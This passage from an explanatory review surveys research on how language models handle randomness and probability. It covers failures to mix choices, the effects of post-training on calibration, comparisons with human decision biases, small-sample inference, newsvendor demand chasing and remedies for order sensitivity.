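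The models' reasoning suggests that they understood the instruction. A keyword search found the outcome of an imagined random draw in about 65% of Gemma 4's replies. Yet the model never picked the less likely letter, so either the imagined draws always gave the likelier one or the model ignored them. When Foster gave the models a tool that returned random numbers, they nearly always used it and mixed almost perfectly. The three commercial models picked the less likely letter 179, 178 and 168 times out of 960, where perfect mixing would give about 166. In principle, they could have mixed without the tool, through ordinary sampling at temperature 1.

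Earlier models behaved similarly. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to answer "1" with various probabilities. The answers switched from nearly all "0" to nearly all "1" when the requested probability passed about 50%. Even a strong preference for one word didn't shift this threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured "sun" over "moon" when their stated probabilities were equal, but never picked "sun" when its stated probability was 49%.

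### When is it right to name the likelier option every time?

One of Yang and Zhang's prompts shows that the right choice depends on the aim. A laboratory is measuring the activity of two similar genes by counting fragments of genetic material, called reads. It has already matched 1,000 reads to gene A and 1,500 to gene B. Another read fits both genes equally well, and the model must assign it to one of them so that the final counts reflect the genes' true activity. All five models tested worked out that they should answer "A" 40% of the time, but they almost never answered "A".

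Suppose there are 500 such reads, and 40% of them come from gene A. Always answering "B" gets 60% of them right, while mixing answers in the stated proportions gets 52% right. But always answering "B" makes the final counts 1,000 for gene A and 2,000 for gene B, which cuts gene A's share from 40% to 33%. Mixing keeps it at about 40%. Maximizing therefore identifies more reads correctly but gives a worse estimate of the genes' shares, which the task was meant to measure.

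Mixing also protects a player whose opponent can exploit a predictable choice, but in Foster's letter task it matters only because the instruction asks for it. No single reply can break that instruction, since "J" is an acceptable answer at any probability above zero. A developer who scores replies one at a time therefore can't detect a failure to mix. Jang and colleagues suggest scoring groups of replies instead.

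Asking for many outcomes in one reply improves the proportions, but often makes them too exact. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) reports that samples from larger models sometimes fit a target distribution better than truly random samples do. In Foster's ten-choice runs, Gemma 4 also split its choices exactly evenly too often, and it matched unequal probabilities too closely. When the stated probability was 1/3, in 44 of 48 runs it picked the named letter exactly three times.

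### How later training changes the choice

Jang and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on five stated distributions, with 200 replies for each. From base to tuned, the average error, again measured by total variation distance, rose from 19 to 34 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, from 20 to 45 in Mistral-7B and from 20 to 54 in Qwen2.5-7B. On a 70/30 target, the tuned Mistral and Qwen models were off by 30 points, the error they would make by always naming the more likely option. But the tuned Llama model was off by only two points on that target, compared with 15 for its base version.

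The developers of OLMo-2 have released versions from each stage of training, so Jang and colleagues could see when the error grew:

- The base model had an average error of 24 points.
- Training on example answers raised it to 32.
- Training on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 41.
- Rewards for answers that a program can check raised it to 44.

More training alone doesn't seem to have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 with much more pretraining, mainly on computer code, had an error of 17 points, slightly below the original base model's 20.

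In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) found the same tendency when they asked models for random integers from 0 to 10. Llama-3.1 base models already favoured 7, and four kinds of later training made the preference much stronger. Training on example answers alone had the smallest effect.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, explain mathematically how rewards can do this. Suppose a model guesses flips of the 70/30 coin and gets one point for each correct guess, so that "heads" earns 0.7 on average and "tails" 0.3. If p is the model's current probability of saying heads, their formula for idealized training makes the log-odds of heads grow at the rate

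0.8p(1 − p).

This is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so training always moves the model towards saying heads every time.

They also argue that a model must settle on one answer even when several earn the same reward, but their formula shows only that the more common of two equally good answers gains on the other when worse answers are also available. When a model guesses the flip of a fair coin, both answers earn the average reward, so the formula predicts no shift toward either. Random variation in training could still make one answer dominate.

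To prevent this collapse, Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the current probability of the answer that earned it. Training can then settle where the answers' probabilities are proportional to their rewards. For the 70/30 coin, the change would train a model to match the odds by saying heads 70% of the time, which is less accurate than always saying heads.

Developers often use a milder remedy and penalize a model for moving away from its starting probabilities. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy for the coin multiplies the starting odds of heads by e^(0.4/β). A model that starts at 70% heads would end up at about 86% with β = 0.4 and 99% with β = 0.1. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in planning tasks, where the variety of outputs kept falling without the penalty. Adding it preserved some variety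 but reduced accuracy in training.

Instruction tuning seems to change which answer a model ranks first, as well as sharpening its probabilities. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) gave models examples from an unfamiliar source, such as one person's survey answers, and tested their predictions of further examples. On categorical data, instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models had higher log loss than their base versions in all 50 comparisons. Maximizing could explain that, since log loss heavily penalizes extreme forecasts that turn out wrong. But the accuracy of the top-ranked answer fell significantly in 35 of 76 comparisons across three model families, and rose in only seven. Sharpening leaves the same answer on top, so in these cases tuning must have changed the ranking. Sorensen and colleagues then trained base models with log loss on examples from many distributions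 instead. These models had lower log loss than the base versions in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons on unfamiliar tasks.

Rewards can also make choices more varied, if variety increases the reward. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, had Gemma 2 models choose repeatedly among buttons with unknown average rewards. A model learned only about the buttons it pressed, so it needed to try several. In one test, the researchers filled the prompt with random earlier choices and then repeated the last one up to 100 times. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, picked the most frequent button 96% of the time, even if its rewards were low. The largest, with 27 billion, did so only 14% of the time, but it tended to pick the most rewarding button it had already tried and leave others untried.

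The largest model often made this greedy choice even after correctly calculating which button to press. Schmied and colleagues asked it to use a standard formula that favours buttons it has rarely tried. It identified the right button 87% of the time, but in those cases it pressed that button only 21% of the time and the greedy one 58%. Training the smallest model on the rewards from whole series of presses made it try more buttons. When the prompt contained ten or fewer repetitions, that training also reduced how often the model copied the most frequent button, from 70% to 35%.

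### Maximizing, copying or overconfidence?

A model that copies the most frequent answer in its prompt can look like a maximizer on coin flips too. If the record contains mostly heads, "heads" is both the most frequent answer and the best guess. Asking which side is less likely to come up next would distinguish copying from maximizing, because a copier would still say heads.

An overconfident estimate is harder to rule out, since a model that samples from one can also choose heads nearly every time. An experimenter can distinguish this from maximizing by giving the model records with different lengths and shares of heads, then comparing its choices with the probabilities it states. The table shows what five kinds of predictor would do after 6 heads in 10 flips and after 60 in 100. A good estimate here is the forecast of an ideal learner with a uniform prior. "Sharpened" means that the odds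 are raised to the fourth power when the model chooses, and "overconfident" means that they are raised to the same power when it estimates.

| Predictor | States after 6 of 10 | Chooses heads after 6 of 10 | States after 60 of 100 | Chooses heads after 60 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good estimate, sampled | 58% | 58% | 60% | 60% |
| Good estimate, maximized | 58% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Good estimate, sharpened choice | 58% | 79% | 60% | 83% |
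| Overconfident estimate, sampled | 79% | 79% | 83% | 83% |
| Good estimate, choice follows confidence that the coin favours heads | 58% | 73% | 60% | 98% |

The sharpened and overconfident predictors make the same choices, so only their stated probabilities distinguish them. The last predictor mixes its choices only while it is unsure which side is more common, so record length identifies it. Nearly even records are the best test for a maximizer. After 52 heads in 100 flips, a maximizer would still choose heads every time, while the overconfident predictor would choose heads about 58% of the time.

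Because stated probabilities can be unreliable, an experimenter could also offer the model a bet that costs 80 cents and pays a dollar if the next flip is heads. A model that estimates a 75% chance of heads should refuse the bet, even if it always predicts heads, while one that estimates 95% should accept.

Published experiments cover only parts of this test. Jang and colleagues compared stated probabilities with choices, but supplied the probabilities in the prompt. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) varied the evidence. Cui and Yu gave a model the number of heads in ten flips and asked how many to expect in the next hundred. A program then simulated ten flips of a coin with the bias implied by the model's answer, gave the model the new count and repeated the process.

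A model that always answers with the raw share of heads eventually gets stuck at zero or ten heads. If it starts with three heads, it ends at ten heads in 30% of runs. GPT-4o mini behaved much like this, which suggests overconfidence after small samples. After ten heads in ten flips, such a model predicts 100 heads in the next 100 flips, while an ideal learner with a uniform prior expects about 92.

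Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-70B reached the same spread of estimates wherever they started. Cui and Yu take this as a sign that these models sample their estimates at random. But if a model always added an imaginary head and tail before calculating the share, its estimates would also stop depending on the starting point, even if it never answered at random. Repeating one prompt and checking whether the estimate varies would test for randomness more directly.

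The same reasoning applies to the extreme coin forecasts that *BayesBench* found in larger models. If those models were maximizing, their forecasts for a fair coin would jump to nearly 0 or 100% as soon as one side took the lead, and would miss by almost 50 points. On coins with a 25% or 75% chance of heads, they would miss by about 25 points. The overconfident predictor in the table would miss by less on the fair coin, because after 54 heads in 100 flips it would forecast only 65%. Larger models may also concentrate their answers for reasons unrelated to estimating a coin's chance of heads. When West and Potts asked for single random integers, the answers from models with 70 billion parameters were further from uniform than those from models with 8 billion, before and after further training.

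At least one recent model can estimate well in one task and maximize in another. Qwen3.8-27B estimated the number of heads in the next hundred flips almost perfectly in Li and colleagues' task. In Foster's task, when the letters had unequal probabilities and the model reasoned before answering, it picked the likelier letter in all 3,840 replies. If it also maximizes when it predicts coin flips, then after 40 heads in 64 flips it should estimate about 62 heads in the next hundred but answer "heads" every time it is asked for the next flip.

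## Do models make the same errors as people?

In the same experiment, people and language models often choose an option at similar rates, but for different reasons. The most detailed evidence comes from *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025), which gave both the same four tasks.

### Similar choice rates

Each task consisted of 100 choices between two options, A and B. After every choice, participants saw the payoffs of both options, so they didn't need to try an option to learn about it. The 110 people each did one task, and more points gave them a better chance of a bonus. The models were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, with 40 runs per task in each of two formats. The chat format presented the task as one long conversation, while the record format also listed every earlier choice and payoff in each prompt. The models had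 to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't reason in writing first.

The table shows how often each group chose B, with the chat format before the slash and the record format after it.

| Task | A pays | B pays | People | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 (90%) or −10 (10%) | 71% | 82% / 90% | 85% / 74% |
| 2 | 0 | −1 (90%) or 10 (10%) | 28% | 49% / 33% | 14% / 16% |
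| 3 | 6 or 0, equally likely | 8 when A pays 6, otherwise 0 | 91% | 59% / 77% | 67% / 96% |
| 4 | 6 or 0, equally likely | 9 when A pays 0, otherwise 0 | 65% | 51% / 53% | 50% / 61% |

On average, B loses 0.1 points per choice in Task 1 and gains 0.1 in Task 2. People and models mostly chose the worse option in both tasks, as if they gave the rare payoff too little weight. The difference between the options is hard to detect, because even after 100 trials of Task 1, B's average payoff is positive about 45% of the time. But this difficulty doesn't fully explain why people chose B 71% of the time in Task 1, or the models' rates, because someone who always chose the option with the better average so far would pick B on only about half the trials.

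B is better on average in Tasks 3 and 4. In Task 3 it never gives less than A, and people soon learned to choose it. In Task 4 it gives less than A on half the trials, and both people and models chose it less often.

### Different habits

Horowitz and Plonsky then compared each choice with what three simple rules would pick. The first rule picks whichever option paid more on the last trial. The second is win-stay, lose-shift, which here means repeating a choice only if it earned a positive payoff. The third picks the option with the higher average payoff so far.

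The table shows how often choices agreed with each rule, averaged over the four tasks. Some choices agree with the first rule by chance. In Task 1, B pays more on 90% of trials, so someone who ignored the last outcome and chose B on a fraction q of trials would agree with the rule 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) of the time. The last column gives this chance level, with ties in Task 3 settled by a coin flip.

| | Last winner | Win-stay, lose-shift | Best average | Chance agreement with last winner |
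|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 67% | 50% | 65% | 64% |
| GPT-4o mini, chat | 78% | 88% | 51% | 58% |
| GPT-4o mini, record | 82% | 71% | 61% | 65% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, chat | 91% | 76% | 57% | 66% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, record | 84% | 62% | 67% | 67% |

People chose the last winner only three percentage points more often than chance, while the models did so 17 to 25 points more often. The difference is clearest in Task 4, where someone would choose the last winner 50% of the time by chance, no matter how often they chose B. In that task, people chose the last winner 58% of the time, and the models did so 87 to 100% of the time.

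Very different processes can therefore produce similar choice rates. Someone who always follows the last winner in Task 1 chooses B 90% of the time, which was also GPT-4o mini's rate in the record format. Someone who recalls three past outcomes at random and picks the option that did better in them chooses B 73% of the time in Task 1 and 27% in Task 2. People's rates were 71% and 28%. The recall rule shows how someone can neglect rare events without paying special attention to the latest one. The close match doesn't prove that people recall three outcomes, and in Task 4 the same rule predicts 50%, while people chose B 65% of the time.

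GPT-4o mini's 49% in Task 2 is more misleading. In that format, the model's choices matched win-stay, lose-shift 92% of the time, and in Task 2 that rule switches options on almost every trial. Option A gives zero points, which doesn't count as a win, so the rule switches to B. B usually loses a point, so the rule switches back. The 49% therefore doesn't show that the model gave the rare gain more weight than people did.

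People also responded to rare events in ways that none of the models did. In Task 1, after B lost ten points, the models mostly avoided it on the next trial and mostly returned to it on the trial after that. People were most likely to choose B three trials after the loss, and then gradually chose it less often. Plonsky and colleagues had found the same wave-shaped response earlier. A surprise also made people more likely to switch, even to the option that had just done badly. People who had chosen A picked B on the next trial 48% of the time if B had just gained a point, but 58% of the time if it had just lost ten.

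Horowitz and Plonsky attribute the wave to people's search for patterns. They suggest that people would notice a real pattern in the payoffs, such as alternation, and that models might not. They propose an experiment to test this but haven't run it.

Foster found that a close match between models' and people's choice rates can also depend on the prizes. His models played a game from an earlier experiment with people, in which one player does better when the two choices match and the other does better when they differ. When one of the matching player's prizes was eight times the base amount, models that reasoned before answering chose the action that could win it in 95 to 99.7% of replies, compared with 96% for people. The equilibrium rate is one half, because the opponent could exploit any other rate. When the prizes were symmetric, all six models, not just Gemma 4, picked the first-listed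 action at least 96% of the time, so their overall rate of one half for each action didn't come from mixing.

### Why other studies disagree

In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached almost the opposite conclusion about memory. They gave three standard psychological tests to GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and to 360 people, 120 per test. In the first test, players drew 80 cards from four decks. Two decks gave large rewards but even larger penalties, so they lost in the long run. All five models did better than people.

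The researchers then fitted a learning model to the choices. They interpreted the results to mean that the language models relied more than people did on outcomes accumulated over many rounds. The language models also chose more consistently and reacted more strongly to outcomes, and all except GPT-4o were more averse to losses.

In another test, which is closer to predicting a biased coin, players guessed whether a coin was hidden in a red or a blue box. They could see how many of the ten boxes were red, so they didn't have to estimate the odds. All the models chose the more common colour nearly every time, even when the split was six to four, while people chose it less often, especially at that split. People also bet more when the odds were better, and the models changed their bets less. But betting high at every split is not a mistake if the goal is the highest expected score, because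 the more common colour is always a favourable bet.

The two studies differed in several ways that could explain their results:

- **Models.** Horowitz and Plonsky chose models partly for their low cost. Two of the five models that Li, Zhang and colleagues used, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, reason before answering.
- **Prompts.** Li, Zhang and colleagues always listed earlier choices and outcomes. In the other study, the record format reduced agreement with the last winner beyond chance from 25 to 17 points for Gemini, but only from 20 to 17 for GPT-4o mini. A full record therefore helps only somewhat.
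- **Feedback.** Horowitz and Plonsky's messages gave the payoffs of both options, so the last winner was obvious. In the card test, players saw only the result for the deck they had chosen, so they had to use earlier rounds to compare decks.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, tested the effect of reasoning more directly. In their game, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red half the time. A player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, in each of which some buttons may be unavailable, and then names the biased one. The researchers compared 46 people, who each played 100 games, with a broad set of models. Eight of the models played with both low and high reasoning effort.

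An ideal player would be right 67.8% of the time. People were right about 61% of the time, as were the best models. To find out where players went wrong, Guiomar and colleagues calculated how well an ideal learner would have done with the evidence each player had collected. The gap between that score and 67.8% comes from pressing the wrong buttons, and the rest of the player's shortfall comes from misjudging the results.

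| | Loss from choosing what to press | Loss from judging the results |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 points | 5.8 points |
| Models with high reasoning effort | 5.1 points | 2.9 points |

People and reasoning models were about equally successful, but people collected better evidence and the models judged it better. Extra reasoning reduced the models' losses from misjudging evidence by an average of 10.9 points, but their losses from pressing the wrong buttons by only 3.0. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning made models explore more like people when there were two options, but that they still explored poorly when there were four.

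Guiomar and colleagues also fitted a memory parameter, β, and a choice parameter, κ. When β is zero, all evidence keeps its full weight. When it is positive, old evidence fades, and when it is negative, early evidence counts too much. If memory is perfect, a player with κ = 1 is matching, which means the chance of naming each button equals the probability that it is the biased one. Large values of κ approach maximizing. For example, if one button has a 70% chance of being biased and the others 10% each, a player names the first button 70% of the time with κ = 1 and 99% of the time with κ = 3.

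More reasoning generally moved β towards zero and raised κ, so it improved both the estimate and the choice. At low effort, the models didn't all make the same error. One model, gpt-oss-20b, kept relying on early evidence for too long, which is the opposite of following the last outcome.

How a researcher asks for a forecast may also matter. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) repeats a published experiment on people, using Qwen3-32B instead. The model saw 40 values of a series and forecast the next ones. In some series, changes fade quickly, so the latest value is little help in predicting later ones. Others are random walks, in which changes last and the latest value is the best forecast. Like the people in the original experiment, Qwen overreacted to recent values, most of all when changes faded quickly.

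But part of this resemblance may come from the prompt. The researchers asked Qwen for the change from the latest value, which directed attention to that value. They did this deliberately because they thought it reproduced what people do when they look at a graph.

Later training is another source of disagreement. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of experiments with 208,021 people and measured how much probability each model gave to people's actual responses. Base models almost always predicted these responses better than their post-trained versions did. The gap was small but grew with newer models. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

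As in Sorensen and colleagues' comparisons, maximizing alone can't explain this result, because the trained models were also worse at ranking people's actual responses first. A new instruction-tuned model may therefore resemble people less than its base version does.

However, predicting people's choices is different from acting like people. Binz and colleagues trained a model called Centaur on human choices and found that it was better at predicting people's responses in new tasks. But when Guiomar and colleagues had Centaur models play the button game, the models did little better than chance.

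### Do models see more false connections than people do?

In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues tested nine models and 100 people per task. In the first task, participants read 39 reports about animals from two communities and chose which community a teammate should come from. One community had 18 good reports out of 26 and the other had 9 out of 13, so the share of good reports was the same. In the second task, they chose between two companies, one with 16 good reports out of 24 and the other with 8 out of 12. In the third, they rated how likely it was that events in two stories were connected, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (a great deal).

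| | People | Average of models | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the community with fewer reports | 46% | 15% | 4–32% |
| Chose the company with fewer reports | 40% | 31% | 6–66% |
| Average rating of the connection | 4.34 | 5.37 | 4.14–6.46 |

Mai and colleagues treat an even split as the unbiased result in the first two tasks. But equal shares of good reports don't imply equal estimates. A learner with a uniform prior, who adds one imaginary good report and one bad one to each record, gives the next animal from the larger community a probability of good behaviour of

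(18 + 1) / (26 + 2) = 0.679,

and one from the smaller community a probability of

(9 + 1) / (13 + 2) = 0.667.

The larger record gives her more reason to think that good behaviour is common there. For the companies, the estimates are 0.654 and 0.643. The evidence therefore supports a slight preference for the community or company with more reports.

A very uneven split can come from a weak preference. A learner who maximizes will always choose the larger community, even though her estimates differ by only about one percentage point. If models maximize and people mix their choices, their answers could be very different even when both form the same estimates from the evidence.

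Four of the models, but no people, took further tests that help measure the preference. In one, the larger community had 16 good reports out of 24 and the smaller had 9 out of 13. With a uniform prior, the smaller community now has a slightly higher estimate, 0.667 to 0.654, but the models still chose the larger one 65 to 78% of the time. That could still be reasonable with a stronger prior, since adding three imaginary good reports and three imaginary bad ones to each record puts the larger community just ahead.

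Another test provides better evidence of a real error. Both communities had 13 reports, with nine good ones in one and seven in the other. Under a uniform prior, the estimates for the two communities differ by 13 percentage points, and the four models chose the better community 61 to 80% of the time. In the original task, where the estimates differed by only one point, they chose the larger community 68 to 95% of the time. Each model had a stronger preference in the original task, though only slightly for Llama. An ideal learner's estimates would differ more in the original task only if her prior were worth more than about 100 imaginary reports, half of them good and half bad.

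The models probably gave too much weight to the number of good reports, at least in the community task. In their explanations, they often treated more good reports as a sign of a better group. This pattern was less consistent in the company task. Asking models to reason step by step narrowed the gap between models and people in the community task from 31 to 20 points, which suggests that quick impressions caused some of the gap.

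The same objection doesn't apply to the third task, because it doesn't depend on the number of reports. In one story, emails between your boss and a coworker increase the day before you learn that you won't be promoted. In the other, the owners of three competing construction companies stay at the same bed and breakfast, and then all three raise their prices. Mai and colleagues treat a rating of 4, labelled "uncertain", as the neutral answer. This is debatable, since competitors who meet before raising prices may well have colluded. But eight of the nine models gave higher average ratings than people did, whichever rating is treated as neutral.

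The models' ratings varied with the evidence in the stories. Four models' average ratings fell to between 2.5 and 2.7 when the order of events was evidence against a connection, and rose to between 6.6 and 7 when the story gave direct evidence of one. GPT-5.2 averaged 6.24 on the original stories and 6.98 with direct evidence, so it rated a suggestive coincidence almost as highly as direct evidence. However, the test used only two stories, and judging whether competitors colluded is very different from predicting a coin flip.

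### Learning a rule that exists

The third test from Li, Zhang and colleagues had a real rule to discover. Players matched cards by colour, shape or number without being told which feature counted. The rule changed after eight correct answers in a row. Over 64 rounds, four of the five models made more correct matches than people, and DeepSeek-R1 made about as many as people did.

Those four models made most of their errors by following the old rule after it had changed, while people and DeepSeek-R1 made more errors of other kinds. This doesn't necessarily mean the four models were less flexible. Even a perfect player can't know the rule has changed until the old rule fails, so a player who makes few mistakes will mostly make this kind.

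Models and people can also learn complex sequences in similar ways. *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025) tested GPT-4o and o3-mini on artificial languages. Both models' learning closely followed people's when the sequences came from a finite-state grammar, a set of rules for which symbols may come next. On a task about word forms, only o3-mini generalized much as adults did, while GPT-4o relied more on which form was most common.

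### People, animals and models compared

None of these studies had both people and models predict a long 70/30 sequence with feedback after every guess. In *Exploring Cognitive Biases in LLM Predictions*, Zaroukian tested only a model, giving GPT-4o mini the results of 100 coin flips or ball draws, 70 of one kind and 30 of the other. The model almost always predicted the more common outcome when asked for one prediction, but did so 81% of the time for coins and 84% for balls when asked for ten. People in Koehler and James's experiment also often mixed their answers when predicting a series of marbles, so the number of predictions requested may affect both people and models.

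The table combines results from different tasks, so it compares general tendencies rather than exact rates.

| | Choice rate | Dependence on the last outcome | Change with experience | Response to a real pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 77% for a 70% outcome, late in 300 trials (Feher da Silva and colleagues) | Weak on average: 67% agreement with the last winner, against 64% by chance (Horowitz and Plonsky) | Move from even choices towards maximizing, but often stop short | Those who match on random sequences are more likely to find a pattern (Gaissmaier and Schooler) |
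| Baboons | All 20 maximized on a 70% option after 2,400 trials (Saldana and colleagues) | No comparable data | Moved from near matching to maximizing within 480 trials | No comparable data |
| Models without built-in reasoning | Near 100% for one prediction, 81–84% over ten (Zaroukian) | Strong: 78–91% agreement with the last winner, against 58–67% by chance (Horowitz and Plonsky) | Little change over 100 trials in most tasks | Near-optimal on many hidden Markov sequences, given enough data (Dai and colleagues) |
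| Reasoning models | Near 100% when the odds are visible (Li, Zhang and colleagues) | No comparable data, but the best models weigh evidence almost evenly (Guiomar and colleagues) | Accuracy rises by about 40 points between 2 and 15 rounds (Guiomar and colleagues) | Often identify simple rules, but less reliably in longer records (Wang and colleagues) |

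## How far can a model's inference from a small sample be trusted?

Suppose a new treatment has worked for seven of the first ten patients, and a doctor asks a language model how well it works. However good the model is, ten results can't support a precise answer. If a learner starts with a uniform prior and assumes that every patient has the same independent chance p of success, her posterior distribution for p is proportional to p⁷(1 − p)³. Its mean is 0.67, and its middle 95% runs from about 0.39 to 0.89. The treatment might fail most patients or help nearly nine in ten, so the results don't justify a confident claim that it works for 70%.

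The learner can justifiably draw weaker conclusions. She should be 89% sure that the treatment works more than half the time, but she should also assign a 27% chance to five or fewer of the next ten patients benefiting.

More data narrow the interval slowly. After 70 successes in 100 it runs from about 0.60 to 0.78, and after 700 in 1,000 from 0.67 to 0.73. Prior knowledge can matter more than a few extra results. If the ten results were flips of an ordinary coin, a learner whose prior confidence in its fairness was equivalent to having seen 50 heads and 50 tails would get an interval of about 0.43 to 0.61. Nobody has such a strong prior about a new treatment, which is one reason to be careful when applying results about coins to other questions.

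### Film ratings and medical symptoms

*BayesBench*, whose coin experiment found overconfident forecasts in larger models, also includes more practical tasks. In one, the same seven models saw a user's ratings of 50 films, one at a time. For each of four types of user, the prompt gave the share of users who belonged to that type and their average rating for each film. Labels such as "Item 14" replaced the titles, so the models couldn't rely on what they knew about films. The models then had to judge the user's type and predict how the user would rate another film.

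The table shows how far the models' probabilities were from an ideal learner's, measured by total variation distance in percentage points.

| Model | Error on the user's type | Error on the new rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |

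The larger models were generally better at identifying the type but worse at forecasting the rating. Maximizing could explain much of this, as it could for the coins. The models were asked what rating the user would give. If the most likely rating has a probability of 40%, a model that puts all its probability on that rating gives the best single answer, but its probability for that rating is 60 percentage points too high. The ideal learner also had an unfair advantage because it had information on how each type rated the new film, which the prompt omitted.

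Another result is better evidence that the models didn't fully use what they had inferred. When the researchers added a sentence naming the type that a model had judged most likely, several models predicted the rating better. The sentence only repeated the model's own inference, so it shouldn't have helped a model that was already using that inference. The gains were small and uneven, though.

The medical task had a similar result. The researchers split 100 cases into short pieces, and a simulated patient revealed one piece per message. Some patients described their symptoms accurately, while others exaggerated them, played them down or insisted on their own diagnosis. By the middle of the conversation, the best models gave the patient's true reporting style a probability of about 80%. But the models' errors in judging how urgent the case was stayed roughly the same as they saw more symptoms.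 Naming the inferred style in the prompt reduced these errors for several of the medium-sized and large models.

Even when patients described their symptoms accurately, the models misjudged 54 to 95% of the cases labelled "urgent", often calling them emergencies. The larger models also tended to move cases that needed only observation down to "routine". These errors resemble the extreme forecasts on coins, but they may have a different cause. Symptoms aren't repeated draws from one source, and there is no exact ideal forecast to compare the models' answers with. Calling an urgent case an emergency can be a sensible precaution, because missing a real emergency is much worse than raising a false alarm, but caution can't explain why the larger models moved other cases down.

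### Do models chase recent demand?

A shopkeeper who orders more stock after one busy day may be reacting to chance. Researchers study this with the newsvendor problem, in which a seller chooses how much to order before knowing the demand. In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) had GPT-4, GPT-4o and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model play 15-round games. Each unit sold for 12 francs, and unsold units were worthless. In the simplest version, the prompt said that demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300, so earlier demand did not help predict the next round. The most profitable order on average was 225 units when each cost 3 francs and 75 when each cost 9.

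Liu and colleagues checked whether each new order moved towards the previous round's demand. The table shows how often this happened in games that began with the higher cost, when the previous order's error was in the smallest quarter of errors and when it was in the largest.

| Player | After small errors | After large errors |
|---|---|---|
| People (from an earlier experiment) | 23.1% | 16.5% |
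| GPT-4 | 72.2% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 100.0% |
| Llama 8B | 37.5% | 69.0% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that models often chase demand more than people do. But their measure counts moves towards demand, and a player can make many of these without chasing it. Suppose a player ignores demand and orders a random number from 1 to 300 every round. After an unusually high order, the next order will probably be lower. Demand was probably lower than the high order too, so the drop counts as a move towards demand. Such a player would move towards demand 67% of the time overall, 53% after the smallest quarter of errors and 83% after the largest quarter. People also kept the same order in most rounds, so fewer of their rounds could count as moves in either direction.

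GPT-4o was probably chasing demand to some extent, but we can't tell from the table how much. If its orders varied less than demand, random ordering alone would produce a figure closer to 50% than to 100%. GPT-4o also justified its orders by treating the latest demand as a reasonable starting point.

Researchers who study human sellers have argued about this problem for years. *Newsvendor Demand Chasing Revisited* used simulations to show that several common measures often detect chasing in orders that don't depend on demand, and recommended a simple correlation instead. *Comment on "Newsvendor Demand Chasing Revisited"* attributed these false positives to orders that are correlated from one round to the next, and defended regression-based measures.

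The choice seems to matter for language models. In *AIM-Bench*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025) measured the correlation between each order and the previous round's demand over 20 rounds and concluded that models chase demand less than people do. Both studies included GPT-4o.

The newsvendor prompt gives the true distribution of demand, so the task tests whether a model ignores irrelevant history. A real shopkeeper doesn't know that distribution, and it may change, so some extra weight on recent sales would be reasonable.

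Models can do much better when a question describes a statistical problem in words. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked twelve models ten questions that psychologists had written to reveal errors in people's beliefs, including neglect of sample size and the gambler's fallacy. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers on all ten questions. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did so on eight each, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash on five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro on two. But many of these questions are famous, so the models may have learned the answers from their training text. A model that correctly answers a textbook question about small samples may not be cautious when it interprets ten real results.

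### Which remedies have researchers tested?

The simplest way to discourage a model from inventing patterns is to allow "no pattern" as an answer. Most of the models that Ishikawa and colleagues tested usually stopped inventing rules for random numbers when they had that option.

Researchers have also tested averaging over different orders of the examples in a prompt. The order can matter as much as the choice of examples. *Order Matters* (2025) measured how much accuracy varied when researchers rearranged the worked examples and when they used different ones. For GPT-5 Nano, the standard deviation was 2.3 percentage points for rearranging the examples and 2.0 for using different ones. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the figures were 1.6 and 2.6.

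*Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) rearranged the answer options instead. Without any correction, accuracy was 10.4 points lower in the worst case than on average. Averaging each answer over two random orders reduced this gap to 7.0 points, over four to 5.0, and over eight to 3.5. Each doubling removed about 30% of the remaining gap, roughly as expected from averaging random errors. Correcting for a general preference for certain positions didn't help, which suggests that the effect of order differed from question to question.

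Averaging improves probabilities more than final answers. When Chlon and colleagues averaged over random orders on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, accuracy rose from 69.8% to 70.1%, and log loss fell only from 0.7235 to 0.7212. On a second set, made from mathematics problems, log loss and calibration improved steadily as the number of orders rose from one to eight, while accuracy stayed near 43%. This makes sense because averaging can make a forecast less extreme without changing which answer is most likely.

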